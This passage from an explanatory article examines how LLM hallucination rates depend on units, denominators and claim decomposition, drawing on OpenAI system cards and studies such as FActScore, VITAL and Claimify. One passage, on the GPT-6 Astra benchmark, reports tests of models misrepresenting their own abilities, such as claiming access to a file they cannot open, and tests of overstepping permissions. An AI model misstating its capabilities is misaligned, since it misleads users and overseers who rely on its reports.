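| Repeated true-or-false judgments | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
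| Repeated grades | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to other answers | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

Similarity worked best for factual questions but was badly calibrated for summaries, perhaps because two good summaries of the same article can be very different. The calibration error can also mislead. A method based on token probabilities had an error of 0.28 on ASQA, slightly lower than that of repeated grades, even though it put nearly all its confidence in the lowest grade and its correlation with quality was 0.01.

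GPT-4 graded the answers in both tasks, and Huang and colleagues wanted the grades to cover relevance, coherence and helpfulness as well as facts. Such a grade can reflect an omission or a misleading emphasis, as defenders of answer-level scores want. But "80% correct" then becomes a judgment of overall quality, which is harder to check than the share of claims that are correct.

### The preface paradox

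Claim scores and an answer score can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a version of this problem. An author has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Makinson's example was a 1952 mathematics textbook by Raymond Wilder, who took responsibility in the preface for the book's errors. A 1982 reprint included three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

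Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the set of beliefs is not, and accepted the awkward implication that the author ought to change some of them. Henry Kyburg had already questioned the principle behind the paradox, that anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that they all will. Critics reply that if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, it is hard to see why a paradox should ever make anyone give up a belief. One possible answer is that inconsistency is tolerable across hundreds of statements but not among four or five.

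Degrees of confidence remove the apparent conflict between trusting each claim and doubting the whole. If a book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A language model could give 0.99 to every claim in a report of 300 such claims and 0.05 to the report as a whole, and be perfectly calibrated at both levels. The apparent contradiction returns only if software converts the scores into labels, marking every claim "reliable" and the report "unreliable".

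Defenders of answer-level scores can also argue that claim scores alone don't determine the chance that the whole answer is correct, because that chance depends on how the errors are related. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the whole answer has a 36% chance of being correct. If the only risk is that the model has confused two people with the same name, so that all the claims are true or all are false, the chance is 95%. If exactly one claim is always wrong, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the wrong one, the chance is zero. The claim scores are identical in all three cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the correct chance for each case.

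## Why the same answers yield different hallucination rates

How errors cluster within answers also affects published hallucination rates. Developers usually publish these rates in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. The rates differ in their units, in which errors they count and in their denominators, and news reports often leave out all three.

### Claims and answers in OpenAI's GPT-5 chart

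OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two new models with the models they replaced. gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web. A language model with web access then looked for errors in the answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, gives three results for each model:

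| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 65% lower than o3's when measured by claim (1 − 4.5/12.7) and 78% lower when measured by answer (1 − 4.8/22.0). gpt-5-main's error rate is 26% lower than GPT-4o's by claim and 44% lower by answer.

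The chart also lets us estimate how many answers would contain an error if errors were independent. The 7.2 correct claims in gpt-5-thinking's average answer are 95.5% of its claims, so the answer has about 7.5 claims in all. The formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ then gives the third column below:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Answers with some error, if independent | Answers with a major error, observed |
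|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 0.34 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 1.12 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 0.63 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 1.01 | 66% | 20.6% |

The observed rates are between a sixth and a third of the predicted ones.

### Severity and clustering

Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's claim rate includes both minor and major errors, while its answer rate includes only major ones. An answer with three minor errors therefore adds three errors to the claim rate but none to the answer rate.

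Clustered errors explain some of the remaining difference. If a model misreads a question or relies on a bad web page, it may make several false claims in the same answer. Each false claim counts towards the claim-level rate, but the answer counts only once towards the answer-level rate.

The chart doesn't separate these effects, but clustering alone is an unlikely explanation. If every error were major, clustering would be the only effect, and gpt-5-thinking's false claims, which average 0.34 per answer, would all have to fall within 4.8% of its answers. Each of those answers would then contain about seven false claims. Since its average answer has only 7.5 claims, those answers would have to be almost entirely false or unusually long.

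If errors were independent, so that only severity mattered, about 15% of gpt-5-thinking's errors would have to be major, compared with 22% of o3's. These shares are believable, but the true ones are probably higher because clustered errors affect fewer answers.

The same calculation suggests why gpt-5-thinking improved more when measured by answer than by claim. If 22% of its errors had been major, as with o3, about 7.2% of its answers would have contained a major error. That would be a 67% reduction, close to the 65% reduction measured by claim. The actual reduction by answer was 78%, so its errors must have been major less often than o3's, or more concentrated in the same answers.

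Mistakes by the grader also affect the two rates differently. People who independently judged the claims the grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. But even a grader that wrongly flagged just one true claim in 100, at random, would add about one percentage point to the claim error rate and put a supposed error in about 7% of answers with 7.5 claims each.

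### When the better model depends on the unit

In OpenAI's chart, o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o by claim (12.7% and 12.9%) but slightly worse by answer (22.0% and 20.6%). These differences are small enough to be chance, but much larger reversals are possible. Here are three imaginary models that each write 100 answers:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Claim error rate | Answer error rate |
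|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60, six in each of 10 answers | 6% | 10% |
| B | 10 | 30, one in each of 30 answers | 3% | 30% |
| C | 3 | 18, one in each of 18 answers | 6% | 18% |

Model B makes half as many false claims as model A, but three times as many of its answers contain at least one. An editor who prints whole answers unread should choose A, while a researcher who takes single facts from many answers should choose B.

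Model B also has a higher answer error rate than model C, but only because its answers are longer. If C wrote ten claims per answer with the same claim error rate, and still made at most one error per answer, 60% of its answers would contain an error. An answer error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers are.

Sentence error rates need the same conversion. Suppose a hospital uses software to write 30-sentence clinical notes, and 1% of the sentences contain an invented detail. Each note then has 0.3 false sentences on average, so a doctor who signs 20 notes a day signs about six false sentences. If the errors are independent, 26% of notes contain at least one.

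### Weighting claims by importance

OpenAI's distinction between major and minor errors is a simple way of giving some claims more weight than others. A more general method gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and computes

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the earlier example of eight statements about a medicine, only the dose was wrong, so equal weights give a score of 87.5%. If the dose has a weight of 10 and every other statement a weight of 1, the score is 7/17, or 41%. If the weights instead fall evenly from 8 for the dose to 1 for the least important statement, the score is 28/36, or 78%.

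Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, leave open where weights for claims should come from. Their main measures, called VITAL, instead use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, whether or not the claim is true. The measures then consider only the vital claims.

To test them, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each of 6,733 questions in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the false copy changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence. The results below are for questions with a single answer. The first row is FActScore, which treats all claims equally, and the last is a method that compares each answer with a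 list of vital facts drawn from reference documents.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, all | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Correct claims, vital only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with a false vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore falls by only 6 points when the key fact is false, because each answer contains about 22 claims. Only about four of those are vital, so the score for vital claims falls by 24 points. The share of answers flagged for a false vital claim doubles, but 45% of the unaltered answers are flagged too, so a flag alone is weak evidence that the main point is wrong.

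Removing the key fact hardly changes the first three rows, since a claim that isn't in the answer can't be false. Some of these omissions do show up in the last row.

VITAL works less well for open-ended requests, such as writing a biography. About 11 of the 29 claims in these answers were vital, and falsifying the key fact lowered the score for vital claims by 7 points and FActScore by 5. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. Importance labels therefore help most when a question has one clear answer, and such answers are also the easiest to judge as a whole.

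The table also gives evidence of clustering that doesn't depend on severity, because its second and third rows use the same vital claims. With 4.3 vital claims per original answer and 72.8% of them correct, independent errors would put a false one in about 75% of answers. The actual figure was 45%. (Some of the difference arises because the number of vital claims varies from answer to answer.)

GPT-4o wrote, altered, labelled and checked the answers, so these results show that the measures respond to errors GPT-4o rates as important. They don't show whether readers would pick out the same claims.

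### How OpenAI's measures changed

OpenAI has changed its tests since GPT-5. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, kept the same two units. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the answer rate includes any factual error, not just major ones. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no claim rate.

| Model and date | Prompts | Claim rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
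| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical of ChatGPT | Minor and major errors | Answers with a major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical of ChatGPT | Any factual error | Answers with a major error |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, high-stakes or flagged by users | Any factual error | Answers with any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | None | Answers with any error |

The flagged prompts come from conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. Counting minor errors further raises the answer-level error rate, so a figure from 2026 could be well above one from 2025 even if the newer model is more accurate.

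For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured how often the model repeated the error that a user had flagged. This avoids having to split the answer into claims or judge how severe each error is, because the user has already picked out a false claim that mattered. However, it doesn't count any new errors in the answer.

Reported improvements also differ in whether they count answers or claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that answers with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI advertised 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. A reader can't tell from these percentages which release improved more.

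### One model, several published rates

Even for a single model, the error rate per claim can fall while the rate per answer rises. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. Lyubimova, writing for AIgazine, reports that the GPT-5.2 card lists the same model at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers.

The text of OpenAI's card confirms the two units, but the values for GPT-5 come from Lyubimova's report. She also reports a major error in 8.8% of GPT-5.1's answers, which agrees with OpenAI's announcement that 91.2% of that model's answers were free of errors.

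Different prompts, a different grader or an updated model could have contributed to the change. The way the grader split answers into claims may also have changed. With 1.1% of claims false and 7.3% of answers containing a major error, the average answer must have at least 6.6 claims, even if every error is major and in a separate answer. If only 15% of the errors were major, as estimated for the first card, the average answer would need about 47 claims. So either the grader found many more claims per answer than before, or a much larger share of the errors was major.

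Sources also report several rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post for businesses, repeats a "hallucination rate" of 10.9% from the news site Mashable without giving a unit. It also repeats 12.7% for GPT-5.1, which equals the share of answers with errors that OpenAI's announcement implies for that model without search. The Mashable figures are therefore almost certainly shares of answers with errors.

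| Rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking | What it measures | Web search | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Incorrect claims | Probably | Lyubimova |
| 5.8% | Answers with a major error | Yes | Lyubimova |
| 6.1% | Answers with errors | Yes | Implied by OpenAI's announcement |
| 10.9% | Probably answers with errors | No | *GPT‑5.2*, from Mashable |
| 12.0% | Answers with errors | No | Implied by OpenAI's announcement |

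The blog post cites the fall in the hallucination rate from 10.9% to 5.8% with browsing, and suggests that companies can check a few critical points instead of every step. But a per-answer rate of 5.8% doesn't show how many false claims those answers contain or where they are, and a company would need to know this to choose which points to check.

OpenAI warns in its announcement that claim error rates are far lower than answer error rates. The GPT-5.2 card reports a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas, including law and finance, without naming the unit. This is presumably the claim rate, since the overall rates are 0.8% for claims and 5.8% for answers.

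### The GPT-6 Astra figure

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. showed these scores, but one from 5:20 p.m. showed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. The original scores were back by the following evening.

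These changes affected the size of the improvement as well as the rates. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first and third versions and 79% lower in the second.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimates. But a few points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details about the benchmark and omits the number of test items. The change from 4.2% to 2% would involve 220 items in a test of 10,000, but only four or five in a test of 200, which could easily be chance.

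The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own abilities, rather than factual errors in the usual sense. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it among the alignment results, next to tests of whether the model oversteps its permissions. The same section describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two are most likely the same test. An error would then be, for example, a model claiming it can open a file that it has no access to. OpenAI doesn't say whether they are the same test, or whether the percentage refers to claims, answers or conversations.

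The Next Web (2026) reported only that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. If the benchmark concerns the model's own abilities, it is meaningless to compare the 4.2% with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% of claims or 4.8% of answers. A reader who did so might conclude that OpenAI's models had barely improved in a year.

### Dividing by the questions a model couldn't answer

AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, produces much higher figures. It consists of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. If R is the percentage of questions the model gets right and W the percentage it gets wrong, the hallucination rate is

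W / (100 − R)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It estimates how often the model answers when it doesn't know the answer.

In June 2026, the website CodingFleet listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as answering 57% of questions correctly, a record at the time, with a hallucination rate of 86%. This means the model gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43% of questions, or 37% of all questions. If it declined the remaining 6%, about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong, not 86%.

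We can apply the same formula to SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The first two columns are from the GPT-5 system card, and the others follow from them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
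| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

gpt-5-thinking-nano is the least reliable of the four when it gives an answer, but by AA-Omniscience's formula it looks far better than gpt-5-thinking. This is because it declines most of the questions it can't answer, while gpt-5-thinking nearly always guesses. Any model that never declines scores 100%, however much it knows.

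The formula can also make a model look worse when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, although it makes no additional errors.

The GPT-5 card also contains claim error rates for long answers to questions from LongFact and FActScore. For these, o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer and checked them in groups of ten with a web browser. The rates for gpt-5-thinking are in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Together with the earlier figures, they give this range for one model:

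| Measure for gpt-5-thinking | Rate |
|---|---|
| False claims, LongFact and FActScore, with search | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| False claims, LongFact and FActScore, without search | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| False claims, ChatGPT prompts, with search | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error, ChatGPT prompts, with search | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers, of all SimpleQA questions, without search | 40% |
| Wrong answers, of SimpleQA questions not answered correctly | 89% |

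Much of this range comes from differences in the questions and in access to search. Only the ChatGPT prompts (4.5% and 4.8%) and SimpleQA (40% and 89%) have two rates for the same answers. The ChatGPT rates are close only because OpenAI left minor errors out of the answer rate. Each SimpleQA answer is a single claim, so the difference between its rates comes entirely from the denominator.

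## How the way an answer is split into claims changes the score

The claim error rate of 12.5% for Elena Varga's biography assumes that the text contains eight claims. A decomposer that splits it less finely might return five:

1. Elena Varga was a Hungarian chemist.
2. Elena Varga was born in Szeged in 1931.
3. Elena Varga studied in Vienna.
4. Elena Varga taught in Zurich and wrote a textbook on dyes.
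5. Elena Varga died in 1998.

Only the claim with the birth year is false, so the error rate is now 20%.

Another decomposer might find all eight claims and add four trivial ones: that Varga was a person, was born somewhere, wrote something and is no longer alive. Or it might add "Elena Varga was born in Szeged in 1931" and "Elena Varga was a chemist born in 1931", which repeat claims already on the list, including the false birth year.

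| Way of splitting | Claims | False claims | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Fine | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Fine, with four trivial claims | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Fine, with two repeats of the birth year | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The highest error rate is more than three times the lowest, although the text and its one mistake are the same. Counting trivial claims lowers the rate, while counting a claim more than once lowers it if the claim is true and raises it if the claim is false.

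The two repeats also lower the confidence in the whole answer. If each scores 0.5, as the birth year did earlier, the product of the scores falls from 0.13 to 0.03, because multiplying them treats one doubt about the birth year as three independent doubts.

### The same biographies, split seven ways

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real text in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They used the biographies released with FActScore, in which 12 language models each wrote about the same 500 people. They split every biography into claims in seven ways and checked each list against Wikipedia with the same automatic verifier.

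Six of the methods prompted GPT-3.5 with different instructions and examples. One of these followed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of an atomic fact, so each claim stated a property of one thing or a relation between two. The seventh extracted the claims with a grammatical parser and used GPT-3.5 only to turn them into fluent sentences.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims that the source sentence supports | Correct claims |
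|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues (2023) | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The coarsest and finest methods gave the same score, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. Without the parser, the scores differed by only 2.3 percentage points. So on average, the number of claims mattered less than Varga's biography might suggest, where the result depends on a single error.

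The parser's low score comes partly from its own mistakes. It turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". FActScore would count that as an error by the model that wrote the biography.

Small differences in the average can still change which model looks better. With the FActScore prompt, Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 46.9% to 43.6%, but with the WiCE prompt it lost by 42.8% to 43.2%. With the parser, GPT-4 fell from first place to third.

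Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the source sentence doesn't support. They also propose measuring a method's quality by its DecompScore, the average number of supported claims it extracts from each biography. The Russell-style prompt scored 42.3 and the WiCE prompt 20.0. But a method could also raise its score by extracting trivial or repeated claims, since the source sentence supports those too. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good split unless someone also reads the claims. When Wanner and colleagues read the claims for two sentences, they found that the FActScore prompt often repeated earlier claims with a little added information.

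### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that trivial and repeated claims can inflate a model's share of correct claims. To address this, their method, Core, filters the list of claims after the decomposer has produced it. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the filter as using mutual information to keep only the key claims.

The filter needs some way to tell that a claim is trivial. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, borrow a measure from Core that compares each claim with a set H of bland statements, such as "Elena Varga exists" and "Elena Varga is a person". The information in a claim c is roughly

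−log P(c | H)

where P(c | H) is the probability that the bland statements imply the claim. If this probability is 0.99 for "Elena Varga was a human being", the claim carries 0.01 units of information. If it is 0.02 for "Elena Varga was born in 1931", that claim carries 3.9.

A perfect filter would reduce each padded list for Varga to eight claims, with an error rate of 12.5%. Filtering wouldn't determine whether to use the eight-claim list or the coarse list of five, because neither contains trivial or repeated claims.

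### Easier checks and extra mistakes

One argument for splitting is that a verifier can judge a short claim more reliably than a long text. Hu and colleagues tested this by having verifiers judge texts with and without splitting. Each verifier scored each claim from 0 to 1, based on evidence from a search. They counted a text as supported if the harmonic mean of its scores (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) was above 0.5.

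Adding trivial claims can change this verdict. Suppose a verifier gives 0.1 to Varga's birth year and 0.95 to the other seven claims. The harmonic mean is 0.46, so the biography counts as unsupported. Four more trivial claims with scores of 0.99 would raise the mean to 0.56, and the biography would count as supported.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. AlignScore was the weakest of the three verifiers and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

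| Texts and verifier | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting usually helped the weaker verifier on each set of texts and hurt the stronger one. The FActScore prompt, which splits most finely, produced the largest gain for AlignScore and the largest losses for the other two verifiers.

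Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Without splitting, a verifier's accuracy is

A(k₀) × (1 − e)

where A(k₀) is its accuracy on a text of the original complexity k₀ and e is the chance of misleading search results. With splitting, it is

A(k₁) × (1 − E)

where k₁ is the lower complexity of a single claim and E combines the errors from splitting with those from many more searches. Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on long texts to 80% on short claims would improve from 57% to 68% overall. A strong one that rises only from 85% to 90% would drop from 81% to 77%. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula is a plausible account of their results rather than a tested one.

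One study varied both text length and the number of claims. It combined sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, then used GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

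Much of the loss of accuracy comes from bad splits. Hu and colleagues list four kinds of error: leaving out context, making a claim ambiguous, splitting too far, and changing the meaning. When they had a model look for these errors and revise its list of claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with the FActScore prompt, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

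### Verifiers differ in the size they handle best

Lu and colleagues looked for the best size of claim for each verifier. They define atomicity as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1 and one with four has 2. (The name is a little confusing, because a higher number means a less atomic claim.) Varga's whole biography, with eight facts, has an atomicity of 3.

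To build claims of different sizes, the researchers started with single facts that people had extracted from biographies written by ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. They repeatedly merged these in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts. They also split some facts into smaller claims, some of them trivial, such as "String exists", and gave the smaller claims an atomicity of −1.

A verifier's confidence can be measured as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". Given evidence from a search, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident when judging single facts, and an older Llama model was most confident when judging pairs. A small T5 model was most confident on groups of four, but this means little because its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all the sizes. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88), but higher confidence does not always mean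 higher accuracy.

This matters because Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to split claims in whatever way made the verifier more confident. At each step, the network decides whether to divide a claim in two, and the reward is the resulting change in the verifier's confidence. They chose this reward because new claims have no human labels. The table compares the trained network with the FActScore prompt, using the Llama 3 verifier and search results:

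| Source and size of the original claims | Confidence, FActScore prompt | Confidence, trained network | Accuracy, FActScore prompt | Accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity AI, two facts | 0.61 | 0.65 | 49% | 75% |
| Perplexity AI, four facts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 0.61 | 0.65 | 74% | 76% |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 0.62 | 0.64 | 84% | 65% |

Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy fell by 19 percentage points in the last one, so a split that makes a verifier more confident can also make its verdicts less accurate. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ChatGPT's text to its more complex claims, which this verifier couldn't judge well.

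If the best claim size varies between verifiers, an "atomic claim" is not a fixed unit, even for the same text. Two laboratories with different verifiers could each have good reasons to split the same answers differently, and they would then publish different error rates.

### How claims lose their context

A claim can also be too small to check correctly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. A decomposer might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", which sounds complete. But if a search showed that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI, the verifier would reject a claim the original text never made.

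Adding the missing context to each claim can remedy this, but it can also spread an error from one claim to the others. Suppose there are two chemists called Elena Varga, and the decomposer uses year of birth to distinguish them. If the answer gives her year of birth wrongly as 1931, the claim "Elena Varga, the chemist born in 1931, studied in Vienna" is false, or at least impossible to confirm, even though she did study in Vienna. If the year is the only error among eight claims, and all eight identify her this way, the error rate rises from 12.5% to 100%.

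Molecular facts, which Gunjal and Durrett proposed in 2024, limit this risk by adding only enough context to identify who or what a claim is about. "The Hungarian chemist Elena Varga" might be enough. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method uses the decomposer's own knowledge to decide which person the text means, even when the text is ambiguous, so it can introduce new mistakes.

Claimify skips a sentence if its meaning remains unclear in context. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company made progress in both areas or that each made progress in a different one. With GPT-4o, Claimify skipped 3.2% of sentences for this reason. It also removes opinions and other unverifiable content.

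Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods using three tests on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. The entailment test checks whether the source text implies each claim. The coverage test measures whether the claims include the checkable details in a sentence and leave out the rest. To test context, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. Missing context counts as a problem only if it changes the verdict, so they didn't have to judge whether a claim had "enough" context.

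DnD splits sentences and adds context in one step. The last column gives the share of claims whose verdict changed between true and false when they included the full context.

| Method | Claims tested | Implied by the source | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
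| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers. Claimify had the best balance on coverage but was only slightly ahead on context. For every method, about 12% of verdicts changed when the claim came with its full context. Chance differences in the search results may explain some of these changes, but 12% is still large compared with the claim error rates in recent system cards, several of which are below 5%.

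*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, August 2026) keeps the context of a fact but scores it separately. It represents the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any conditions as qualifiers. In the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding overseas departments, the core fact is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are its qualifiers. The verifier receives all three parts together, but each counts as one unit in the score. If only the year were wrong, the statement would score 2 out of 3, whereas VeriScore would keep it as a single claim and give it 0.

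Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies with the share of facts that human annotators judged correct. With Qwen3.5-397B as the model, the average gap was 0.082 for TriQua and 0.090 for VeriScore. TriQua's gap rose to 0.092 when each fact was scored together with its qualifiers, but only to 0.085 when repeated units were counted more than once. Giving partial credit by scoring qualifiers separately therefore helped more than removing repeats. However, the human scores depend on FActScore's way of splitting text into facts, so a smaller gap shows closer agreement with that convention rather than with a neutral standard.

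TriQua doesn't remove the need to choose how to split an answer, either. In Varga's biography, "1931" could be a qualifier of "was born in Szeged", which leaves the total at eight units. But if "on dyes" is a qualifier of "wrote a textbook", the total rises to nine and the error rate falls to 11.1%.

### Judging a text without splitting it

If splitting is so sensitive to these choices, a verifier might do better without it, and TriQua's results suggest this for short texts. On ClearFacts, a set of difficult claims with evidence, Qwen3.5-397B reached an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged each claim directly, 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. Liu and colleagues found that splitting made the verifier too strict, because rejecting any part of a claim meant rejecting the whole claim.

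Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two approaches more directly. A model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one version, Zhang told the model to split the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference. In another, the model judged the whole candidate by a short list of criteria. In a third, it was told to split the reference instead and check whether the candidate covered each part. Within each comparison, the model and texts were the same and the instructions were about equally detailed.

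Each set of questions had 400 candidate answers. On ASQA, where each question has several correct answers, 200 candidates were copies of the reference and 200 contained only the first half of the correct answers. On TruthfulQA, 200 were copies of the reference and 200 were common misconceptions.

| Questions and judge | Splits the candidate | Doesn't split | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
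| ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% |

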